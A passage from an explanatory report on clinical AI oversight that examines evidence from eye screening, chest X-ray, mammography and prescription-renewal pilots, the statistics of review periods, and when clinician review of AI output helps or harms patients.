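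Results from outside the trial are more mixed. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a test of the device in the Hoorn Diabetes Care System, where three retinal specialists graded the images. The AI's sensitivity was 91% on one grading scale and 68% on another, although its output was the same both times. It identified only 62–64% of vision-threatening cases as vision-threatening, though it may have referred some of the rest as milder disease. A more recent study, *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, reports a high proportion of false positives, each of which can send someone to a specialist unnecessarily.

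Even the lower sensitivity may be good enough if the alternative is no examination. If 55% of 1,000 people with the disease see a specialist who never makes a mistake, she finds 550 cases. If the AI examines 90% of the same 1,000 people, it finds about 785 cases at the trial's sensitivity and 612 at 68%. The 90% figure is an assumption, but not a far-fetched one. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that autonomous AI raised the completion rate among young people with diabetes to 100% in the randomised ACCESS trial. Finding the extra cases helps only if those patients then see a specialist.

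*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that "autonomous" means no physician interprets the image at the point of care, and that the device picks out people for referral but doesn't make a final diagnosis. Clinicians still diagnose the patients it refers. The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the device. The weak point is that no specialist sees the patients the AI clears, so a miss may stay hidden until the next yearly examination or until the patient's sight gets worse.

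### Chest X-rays that nobody reads

Most proposals for chest X-rays have the AI report the clearly normal ones by itself and leave the rest to radiologists. In *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts*, Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues (2023) described software at two NHS trusts that could report about 20% of X-rays without a radiologist. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach because Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs and patients with abnormal X-rays would get their reports sooner. They also point out that fully autonomous reporting is illegal in Britain because radiation rules require a human to sign every report. The EU does not ban such products outright, and the company Oxipit has European certification for one.

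The best British evidence comes from *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026), a year-long silent trial at five NHS hospital sites. The AI processed real cases, but nobody acted on its output, and radiologists' reports guided care as usual. The AI classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays (20%) as normal. Experts reviewed the cases where the AI and the radiologist's report disagreed, and found 31 clinically significant misses by the AI.

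Storey and colleagues report this as a miss rate of 0.05%, dividing the 31 misses by all 63,083 X-rays, including the 80% that a radiologist would still read. For a patient whose X-ray no radiologist would read, the risk is 31 in 12,422, or about one in 400. It could be higher, because the experts didn't review the roughly 11,700 X-rays that the AI and the radiologist both considered normal.

One in 400 may still be better than current practice. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, by Plesner, Müller and colleagues, compared an AI with the reports that Danish hospitals had issued. The AI flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, while the reports flagged 72.3%. It did so by being very cautious, and cleared only 28% of the normal ones. In Plesner's next study, however, the AI made critical misses twice as often as radiologists (2.2% against 1.1%), HCPLive reported. Plesner attributes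 this to radiologists taking the patient's situation into account. He concludes that an AI reporting alone has to be more sensitive than a radiologist to maintain the same standard of care. He told RSNA that, with suitably cautious settings, the AI could still have reported more than 20% of X-rays.

The largest savings come from Moscow. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations*, Vasilev describes 575,549 check-ups, of which AI sorted 54.8% as normal. Clinically significant discrepancies occurred in 0.05% of all check-ups, or about one in 1,100 of the X-rays the AI cleared. The calculated cost saving was 43.7%. Russia did not yet have a legal basis for leaving the radiologist out.

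A British hospital shouldn't expect the Moscow figures, because most hospital patients are ill, unlike most people at a routine check-up. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026), a review of 11 studies by Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, reports AI specificity close to 100% in the general population but around 70% among hospital patients. The review also reports zero false alarms for the Moscow study, which is hard to believe of any test on half a million people.

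Vasilev and colleagues' own grading doesn't really support their conclusion that these systems are ready for clinical practice. They rate the certainty of the evidence as low, five of the 11 studies had a high risk of bias, and only two were prospective. Vasilev also led the Moscow study that the review uses as its benchmark. In another study they include, an AI in India cleared 99.8% of a million X-rays but missed 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal ones, which shows why the share of work saved is a poor guide to safety.

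Taking away the normal X-rays also changes the job of reading the rest. Nash and colleagues expect radiologists to face a more tiring list of difficult cases, and worry that someone who rarely sees a normal X-ray will become less sure what one looks like. Hospitals would also lose the routine check of comparing the AI's report with a radiologist's for the X-rays the AI cleared. Nash and colleagues suggest giving radiologists a random selection of those X-rays, which would help with both problems. It wouldn't help a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, for whom a radiologist who read the request could suggest a CT scan even if the X-ray really was normal.

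### Mammography with fewer human readings

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, so the programmes can reduce human reading and still have a person look at every image. The two biggest studies of AI in such programmes are MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, and PRAIM, an observational study in Germany.

| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 105,915 | 461,818 |
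| What the AI did | Scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas | Tagged the clearest mammograms as normal and warned radiologists who passed a suspicious one |
| What radiologists did | One read scores of 1–9, two read scores of 10 | Two read every mammogram |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 with AI, 5.0 without | 6.7 with AI, 5.7 without |
| Women recalled for more tests, per 1,000 | 20.9 with AI, 19.4 without | 37.4 with AI, 38.3 without |
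| Fewer human readings | 44.2% | None (56.7% in a simulation) |

In the MASAI trial, radiologists did 61,248 readings in the AI group and found 338 cancers, compared with 109,692 readings and 262 cancers in the other group (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* describes the scoring rule.

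Finding more cancers doesn't prove that the AI group had fewer misses. To check that, researchers have to wait and count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the other group (1.76 per 1,000).

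The trial tested whether the AI group did at most 20% worse than the control group. The ratio between the groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the AI group narrowly passed. The "12% reduction" in the headlines is the best single estimate, but the data are also consistent with a 35% reduction or an 18% increase. The trial does show that radiologists could do 44% fewer readings without missing many more cancers, which is the strongest evidence so far for reducing human review.

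The extra detections are harder to interpret, because the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening would probably have found many of the others anyway, and finding them sooner is a benefit if earlier treatment helps. Some might never have caused harm. Later screening rounds should show how many belong to each group.

The MASAI trial provides no evidence on leaving mammograms unread by a radiologist. In ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), Gommers says the study doesn't support replacing professionals, because at least one radiologist still has to read each image. The radiologists in the trial were also moderately to highly experienced, and a beginner reading alone might do worse.

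In the PRAIM study (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*), radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI. Some used the AI viewer to open mammograms tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for harder ones, so the mammograms read with and without AI weren't comparable. The researchers corrected for this statistically and tested the correction in several ways, but PRAIM is still weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the AI.

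PRAIM is more useful than MASAI for estimating what would happen if nobody read the mammograms that AI tags as "normal". In PRAIM's AI group, the software tagged 154,891 mammograms as normal. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of those women for more tests, and 20 had cancer. Leaving these mammograms unread would have spared nearly 1,900 women a needless recall but missed 20 cancers. In a simulation of that policy, cancer detection was still 16.7% higher than without AI, because the AI's warnings had led radiologists to 204 cancers they would otherwise have missed.

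The count of 20 is probably too low. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag, and they spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms that had it, compared with 30 seconds on those without a tag or warning. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that the AI had rated normal, or 23 per 100,000, compared with 13 per 100,000 in the AI group. The difference could come from chance or from the way radiologists picked their cases, but it would also be expected if the tag made them look less carefully. Eisemann and colleagues won't know how many cancers the screening missed until they have two to three years of follow-up.

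Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, replaced one of the two radiologists with AI. Eisemann and colleagues summarise the result as 4% more cancers and 4% fewer recalls. ScreenTrustCAD's senior author, Fredrik Strand, told AuntMinnie that AI can now "assist and replace radiologist reads" in screening. A hospital that wants to do the same needs to test the AI on its own images first. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's AI, used as a second reader on past NHS mammograms, cut simulated reading time by 32%. When the researchers connected it to 12 working sites, the new images differed enough that they had to reset its threshold.

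### What a review period can prove

Most hospitals will never run a trial the size of MASAI. They will review some cases and relax if nothing goes wrong, but how much this proves depends mainly on how many cases they reviewed.

Suppose physicians review 250 cases and find no harmful error. If the true rate of harmful errors is *p*, each case has a 1 − *p* chance of being free of them, and the chance that all 250 are is (1 − *p*)^250. At a rate of 1.2% (about one case in 83), this is 0.988^250, or about 5%. Statisticians call 1.2% the 95% upper limit, because any higher rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of cases approximates this limit.

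| Cases reviewed without a harmful error | The true rate could still be | Harmful errors per month at that rate, in 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 24 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |

These limits assume that the reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, the true error rate could still be 2.4% even when they find no errors in 250 cases. The limits also assume that later patients resemble those in the review, so Utah's switch to counting 250 renewals per group of drugs was worthwhile.

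Reviewing a random sample is weaker still. If clinicians review 5% of a hospital's 2,000 monthly cases, they see 100. At an error rate of 0.5%, about ten patients a month receive a harmful decision, and the sample has about a 39% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.995^100). The hospital would need six months of samples for a 95% chance of including an error, and by then about 60 patients would have received a harmful decision.

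If the error rate doubled from 0.5% to 1%, the chance of seeing at least one error in a monthly sample of 100 cases would rise from 39% to 63%. Nobody could tell from one month's sample that the rate had changed. A small random sample can reveal a gross failure, such as an update that breaks one case in ten, but it can't confirm that a harm is rare. Stating the sample size as a percentage also hides how small it may be, since 5% of the cases in a clinic that sees 200 a month is ten.

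### Agreement and accuracy

Most pilots count an AI's answer as an error only if the reviewer disagrees with it. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. The reviewer sees its answer first, corrects ten of the errors and accepts the other 40. They agree on 990 cases, so the company reports 99% agreement, although the AI is right only 95% of the time, and it would report 100% if the reviewer accepted every answer without checking.

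Disagreement between the AI and the report can be misleading too. The reports in Plesner's first study identified only 72.3% of abnormal X-rays. A hospital that treated those reports as correct would have marked many of the AI's correct flags as false alarms.

For a check to be independent, the reviewer's answer must not depend on the AI's. The reviewer should judge the case before seeing what the AI decided, and shouldn't work for the company that sells the AI. She also needs better information than the AI had. The Wisconsin graders had extra scans, and someone checking a renewal would need more than the history the AI took. The hospital should define an error beforehand, because a change of grading scale lowered the eye device's sensitivity from 91% to 68%.

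The checked cases must include some on which the AI and the first reviewer agreed, since any error they both made will be among those cases. Where possible, someone should also find out what happened to the patients later. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of AI in mammography, includes six studies that measured error rates. Four counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The other two counted only cancers found at screening, so they recorded a cancer that everyone missed as a correct result.

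This is far too much work to do for every case but feasible for a few hundred, and a few hundred properly checked cases are worth more than several thousand in which the clinician simply agreed with the AI.

### The dispute over withdrawing review

Doctors' and patients' groups have objected to the later phases of Utah's pilot, in which Doctronic's AI would renew prescriptions before any physician looks at the case. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, argued in a June letter to the state's licensing board that a doctor may notice a patient is getting worse when handling a refill request. It also said that agreement rates "standing alone" don't show that the AI is safe to use independently. It wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the AI misses significant problems, wrongly approves or refuses refills, or does worse for underserved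 patients.

The College opposes autonomous renewals "unless and until" that evidence exists. Public Citizen wants a licensed clinician to meaningfully review each patient's circumstances, and fears that staged pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous". In *State Medical Boards Should Oppose AI-Enabled Prescription Renewal Systems*, Public Citizen and ten other organisations have asked the national federation of medical boards to push for the same position in every state.

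Public Citizen also warns that busy physicians will rubber-stamp what the AI produces. This weakens the case for its main demand, because a physician who rubber-stamps every renewal does not protect patients. To address this, it proposes requiring companies to document when clinicians override the AI. Such records would be useful, but a low override rate can mean either that the AI is good or that the physician is inattentive.

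Supporters of staged autonomy argue that delays in care also harm patients. Many people in Utah have no primary care provider, and a patient can run out of blood-pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment. Public Citizen replies that staff shortages can't justify weaker safeguards, but this doesn't account for the harm caused by waiting. Supporters also point to cost, and to studies like those above in which AI did as well as clinicians or better. The public doesn't seem persuaded yet. Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

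The screening studies are evidence against a permanent rule that a physician must approve everything, but they don't apply well to prescriptions. The eye device was tested in a trial against an independent standard, and specialists see the patients it flags. Researchers in the MASAI trial followed patients for two years to count missed cases. Nobody has done anything similar for AI prescription renewals, where the published evidence is agreement with the company's own physicians. The College is right that this evidence isn't enough to justify withdrawing review.

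Having physicians review renewals after the AI has issued them would address many of both sides' concerns. Patients would get their tablets at once, and a physician would still look at every case within a day or so. This saves no physician time, so it doesn't lower costs, and it suits only drugs for which a few days of wrong treatment do little harm. Utah's original agreement planned a phase of this kind of review for 1,000 patients. If the phase were extended to 3,000 renewals in each group of drugs and physicians found no harmful errors, the results would rule out a harmful error rate above 0.1% instead of 0.3%, provided physicians notice the errors that occur.

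## Working out what a reviewer adds

A review period can put an upper limit on the rate of harmful errors an AI makes, but it doesn't establish whether patients are safer with the reviewer than without her. She removes some of the AI's errors and adds some of her own, and she may add more or fewer than she removes.

### The error rate after review

We can work out what a reviewer adds from three rates: the AI's error rate (*e*), the share of its errors that the reviewer catches (*c*), and the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides (*f*).

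The AI gets a share *e* of cases wrong. The reviewer misses 1 − *c* of those errors, so *e*(1 − *c*) of all cases stay wrong. The AI gets the other 1 − *e* of cases right, and she spoils a share *f* of them, which adds (1 − *e*)*f*. The error rate that reaches patients is therefore:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without the reviewer, the error rate would be *e*. She lowers it only if she corrects more errors than she introduces, which is when *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. The formula assumes that she corrects every error she catches, so replacing one wrong dose with another counts as a miss.

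The table applies it to two invented systems.

| Out of 10,000 cases | Weaker AI (*e* = 10%, *c* = 60%, *f* = 3%) | Better AI (*e* = 1%, *c* = 30%, *f* = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the AI | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 600 | 30 |
| Errors she misses | 400 | 70 |
| Correct outputs she spoils | 270 | 99 |
| Errors that reach patients | 670 (6.7%) | 169 (about 1.7%) |

Review cuts the weaker AI's error rate from 10% to 6.7%, but raises the better AI's from 1% to about 1.7%. The second reviewer raises the error rate even though she wrongly overrides the AI only a third as often as the first reviewer does.

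The better AI leaves her almost no room for mistakes. It is right in 9,900 cases, so if she wrongly overrides 1% of them, she creates 99 errors and must catch 99 of the AI's 100 errors just to break even. If she catches 30, she can wrongly override only about one correct output in 330.

The better AI is still the better purchase, because 1.7% is far below 6.7%. But a review that helped with the old system may not help with the new one.

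These sums give every error the same weight, which is often wrong in medicine. Suppose the 30 errors she corrects are mostly dangerous overdoses, while most of her 99 wrong overrides lead to an unnecessary blood test. Review then does more good than harm even though it raises the number of errors. In general, review reduces total harm if the average error she corrects would have done more than 3.3 times (99/30) as much harm as the average error she adds.

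That argument depends on her catching the severe errors in particular, and many of those are hard to see. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested language models and clinical search tools on questions based on those that generalist doctors had sent to specialists. Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to suggest a critical test. A reviewer can miss an omission even after checking every recommendation on the screen.

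### Why checking falls off as the AI improves

The better AI's reviewer also had a lower catch rate, which is probably realistic. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how engineers in industrial plants and aircraft install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because if human judgement isn't good enough to make the decision, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept.

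Staying attentive is also difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. She also wrote that operators stop monitoring equipment properly once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a doctor can tick a box marked "reviewed" without taking in what the AI produced.

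Psychologists have found a similar effect in visual search, where people look for a target in a cluttered image. When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them, partly because they give up sooner on each image. A radiologist looking for the AI's occasional miss is doing a similar task. Someone checking one drafted letter after another has more to do than a person watching a dial, so the half-hour figure doesn't transfer directly, but she also finds no error in almost all of her searches.

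Reviewers also correct fewer errors per hour as errors become rarer. If a careful review takes three minutes, the first reviewer in the table corrects an error about every 50 minutes, and the second about every 17 hours. A doctor with patients waiting will reasonably wonder whether that time would do more good elsewhere.

The errors that remain are also likely to be plausible, because developers fix the mistakes people notice, and those tend to be obvious. Annie's false summary came from "Health Hospital" in "Health City", which should make any reader suspicious. A better model would probably give the real hospital's address but could still invent the diabetes.

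### Reasonable reliance and bias

A doctor can accept a wrong output without being biased. If she knows that an AI is right 99% of the time and has no reason to doubt it in this case, accepting its answer is sensible, even though she will be wrong once in a hundred cases. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) define automation bias as giving the AI's information too much weight relative to one's own, and automation neglect as giving it too little. By this standard, a doctor who approves penicillin on the AI's suggestion is biased if she has just read about the patient's allergy, but not if nobody recorded the allergy and the patient didn't mention it.

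How a doctor divides her time between cases partly shows whether her reliance on the AI is reasonable. If it is, she spends less time on the routine renewals that the AI handles well and more on a patient unlike those in its tests. If she spends the same four seconds on both, she isn't using what she knows about the system.

However, even perfectly reasonable reliance on AI can make decisions worse. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a decision-maker who sees the AI's advice and then chooses how much more evidence to gather, which takes effort. She knows exactly how informative the advice is and reasons without error. In the paper's example, treatment greatly helps severe patients, slightly helps low-risk patients and harms a third group. Without the AI, she orders tests that help her distinguish the groups. With it, she can become confident enough to skip the tests,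 which saves effort but makes her treatment decisions worse on average.

Chen and colleagues also prove that making an AI more informative can worsen decisions before it improves them. None of this can happen with only two possibilities, such as disease present or absent, so these effects matter more for choosing a treatment than for reading a single finding on a scan. The result is mathematical and gives no estimate of how often real doctors stop investigating too early.

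The claim that its doctors aren't biased therefore gives a hospital little reassurance. A doctor may be right to rely on a good AI, but if she approves its output without checking it, her approval adds nothing to the AI's accuracy, and the hospital shouldn't count it as a second check.

### AI alone, clinician alone and both together

Experiments can compare a clinician working with AI against either the clinician alone or the AI alone. The first comparison is relevant to a hospital that has no AI yet, and the second to one deciding whether to keep a reviewer. In many studies, the pair outperforms the clinician alone but not the AI alone.

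*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary, combining 370 results from 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, but worse than the better of the two partners working alone by 0.23. When the human was the stronger partner, the pair did better than the human alone by 0.46, but when the AI was stronger, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

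Vaccaro and colleagues describe one experiment in which people identified birds in photographs correctly 81% of the time and an AI 73%, while together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people managed 55% and the AI 73%, but together they reached 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. The experiments they reviewed date from 2020 to mid-2023, and many participants were students or paid online workers, so the effect sizes may not carry over to doctors using current models.

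#### Trials with language models

The best-known medical example is now rather old. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with ordinary reference sources 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, using a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand. Inexperience may partly explain why physicians with GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone, since 29 of the 50 used such chatbots less than once a month or had hardly tried them.

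*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with the same cases and a more helpful design. The trial's version of GPT-4 compared its diagnoses with the clinician's and set out where they disagreed. The 70 clinicians averaged 75% unaided, 82% when they gave an initial answer and then consulted the AI, and 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first. Most of the gain came from fewer very poor answers, which matters if those are the ones that harm patients.

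The AI alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from the assisted clinicians' scores. The better design therefore seems to have closed most of the gap, but the clinicians showed no sign of improving on the AI. When the AI gave a second opinion, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Newer models haven't removed the gap. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 generalist physicians wrote better treatment plans with access to GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, than without AI, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone. Those who used it exchanged only about two messages with it per case and left out many of its good recommendations. If they had adopted all of its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both what they wrote and what GPT-5.4 produced in those conversations, so the physicians were contributing something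 the AI had missed. Their scores may be too low, because busy doctors leave a lot implied and the automated grader often counted an implied action as missing.

The gap is wider for rare diseases. *RareLens* (2026) reports that an AI system working alone handled 21.3% of cases successfully from start to finish, compared with 10.0% for physicians using it and 0.8% for unaided physicians. Physicians using the AI therefore succeeded more than ten times as often as unaided physicians, but less than half as often as the AI alone.

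Some results are more encouraging. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), AI advice led individual physicians to correct 35% to 47% of their initial misdiagnoses. They sometimes dropped a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion, but among the senior doctors the gains outweighed the losses. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial in which physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer, and again did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. It also cites 2026 reviews that find an average benefit over unaided clinicians, with a substantial risk of bias in the underlying studies.

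#### When the pair beats both

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives a condition equivalent to the one above and applies its theory to seven clinical studies. In each study, clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. The published counts of who was right at each step are enough to calculate *e*, *c* and *f*.

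| Task | Clinicians alone: wrong | AI alone: wrong (*e*) | Catch rate (*c*) | Wrong override rate (*f*) | Both together: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 21.2% | 22.2% | 86% | 11.2% | 11.8% |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 23.1% | 27.1% | 42% | 5.5% | 19.8% |
| Endoscopy for ulcerative colitis | 17.4% | 20.0% | 63% | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| Endoscopy for small-bowel lesions | 22.3% | 19.2% | 39% | 9.9% | 19.7% |
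| Endoscopy for bleeding risk | 27.0% | 16.5% | 49% | 16.3% | 22.1% |
| Knee MRI | 23.7% | 19.8% | 66% | 20.0% | 22.7% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 40.7% | 30.0% | 29% | 17.3% | 33.6% |

In the top three studies, clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI, and the clinician and AI together did better than either alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than clinicians, and the two together did worse than the AI alone. This is the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found.

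The knee radiologists caught 66% of the AI's errors, compared with 42% for the colorectal endoscopists. But they also overrode one in five of its correct answers, so they corrected 203 errors and introduced 249. A hospital that measured only their catch rate would have thought the review was working well.

Campagner and colleagues call the four failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it. Their own counts suggest a different cause, because clinicians trusted the AI too little far more often than too much. Across those four studies, the AI was right and the clinician's first diagnosis wrong 2,016 times, and clinicians kept the wrong diagnosis in 1,339 of those cases. The AI was wrong and the clinician's first diagnosis right 1,188 times, and clinicians gave up the correct diagnosis in only 169. They may have been reluctant to change an answer they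 had already written down. The AI was also simulated in all four studies, and doctors might respond differently to a product they knew.

Agarwal and colleagues found similar neglect among 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI, a 2019 model, was more accurate than 78% of them, but seeing its predictions didn't improve the radiologists' average accuracy. The predictions helped when they ruled out an abnormality with high confidence and made readings worse when they were uncertain.

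Part of the explanation is that radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its reading as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. If a faint shadow misleads both the radiologist and the AI, the radiologist takes the AI's answer as confirmation and becomes more confident in a mistake. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the best arrangement would give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. If missing a disease is very harmful, radiologists would still handle about half of the cases.

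### Whether reviewing a better AI makes care worse

These results support an uncomfortable argument. If an AI is more accurate than the clinicians who review it, and they introduce more errors than they correct, then requiring a clinician to approve every output harms patients. The harm will tend to grow as AI improves, unless clinicians' wrong overrides fall at least as fast as the AI's errors. The argument is sound within its limits, and calling the reviewer a safeguard doesn't answer it. There are four main replies, some much stronger than others.

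**Unusual patients.** In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula may predict quite well whether a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. A doctor may likewise know that a patient can't swallow tablets or has stopped taking them. But doctors also see exceptions where there are none, and then they override the formula wrongly. Their review therefore helps with unusual patients only if they recognise real exceptions more often than they invent false ones.

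Narrowing the doctor's right to override the AI could help. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that no general rule for combining two predictions is reliable unless it essentially always follows the same party. It suggests a workable exception, which is to let one party step in only for obvious cases. A hospital could ask a doctor to override an accurate AI only when she can name a fact it lacked or got wrong. She would miss some errors she might have caught by instinct, but when the AI is right 99% of the time, avoiding wrong overrides usually matters more.

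**Correlated failures.** A faulty update can repeat the same error in every hospital that installs it, so it can affect more patients than one doctor's bad habit. Suppose an update raises the better AI's error rate from 1% to 20%, while the reviewer still catches 30% of its errors and wrongly overrides 1% of its correct answers. Review then lowers the error rate by 5.2 percentage points, from 20% to 14.8%. When the AI is working normally, review raises the error rate by 0.7 points. On these numbers, the AI would have to be faulty about 12% of the time before reviewing every case reduced errors overall.

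The calculation leaves out the reviewer's most useful contribution, which is to warn the hospital so that it switches the system off. She can do that by checking a modest sample of cases, which will reveal a failure this large. Her ability to give that warning is therefore a better argument for sampling than for requiring her to approve every case.

A human reviewer is also valuable only if her mistakes differ from the AI's. In *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, Damar and Yaman (2026) compared an AI with one emergency physician on the chest X-rays of 920 patients and found that their errors partly differed. Combining the AI's and the physician's findings detected more disease but also raised more false alarms. Wu and colleagues found that AI models from different companies can also catch some of each other's errors, so a second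 model might do part of the reviewer's job.

Such checks lose their value if one party copies the other. In a study by Everett and colleagues, the AI was supposed to list diagnoses independently of the clinician. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician entered them first, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

**Values and consent.** Some decisions depend on what the patient wants, however accurate the AI is. An AI may be right that chemotherapy offers a 90-year-old the longest survival, but she may prefer to spend her remaining months at home. She is entitled to have someone explain the choice to her and to refuse treatment. This is a strong reason to keep a clinician in the conversation, but a much weaker reason to have the clinician re-read the scan, since the patient's wishes have no bearing on whether the tumour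 is there.

Most of these experiments give the doctor and the AI the same finished description of a patient. Somebody has already asked the questions, examined the patient and decided what to write down. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases skip this work and may favour language models, which often learn from similar written cases. A doctor in a clinic can see that a patient looks much sicker than last week, but an AI reading the notes can't detect this unless somebody has recorded it.

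Agarwal and colleagues tested part of this reply by giving some radiologists the patient's history, which the AI never had. The history brought their assessments 4% closer to those of a panel of specialists, which was too little to make up for the AI's greater accuracy. But a radiologist who reads images remotely knows unusually little about the patient, and a family doctor who has treated someone for ten years probably has much more to add. The case for replacing the reviewer is therefore stronger for remote image reading than for a family doctor's decisions about her own patients. A hospital should test clinicians with the records and patient contact they have in ordinary work.

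## Testing whether clinicians catch the AI's errors

To know what its reviewers add, a hospital needs their catch rate, the share of AI errors they catch. Researchers measure this with seeded errors. They take cases with known answers, show clinicians correct AI output on some and deliberately wrong output on others, and compare the results.

### What the experiments compare

In a hypothetical experiment, doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly by themselves, 85% when an AI gives them the right answer and 55% when it gives them a wrong one. The gap between right and wrong advice is 30 points, but half of that is the benefit of right advice. Wrong advice lowers accuracy by 15 points compared with having no AI. Many experiments have no unaided group, so researchers can measure only the full gap between right and wrong advice.

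Without an unaided group, researchers can also easily blame the AI for mistakes that doctors would have made anyway. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only 140. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of the 51 consultations where they saw it (57%) and in 19 of the 47 where it was hidden (40%).

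Hard cases evidently lead doctors and AI to the same mistakes. After adjustment, seeing the AI's wrong suggestion raised doctors' agreement with it by 17 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to 37, so there may be no effect. These errors were the AI's own, not planted. The tool helped overall, and doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with it and 62% without it.

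Researchers also have to decide what counts as following the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with trainees in breast imaging, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. That rule is sensible for studying psychology, but a hospital measuring how often clinicians catch the AI's errors should count every final output that is still wrong as a miss, even if it no longer matches the AI's.

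### Physicians who had trained to use AI

Training is the usual remedy for automation bias, so the most useful trial is one in which every doctor already had some training. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. *NEJM AI* published the trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, in 2026.

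The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary reference sources and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model. Half the physicians were offered the model's unaltered recommendations. The other half were offered a set in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

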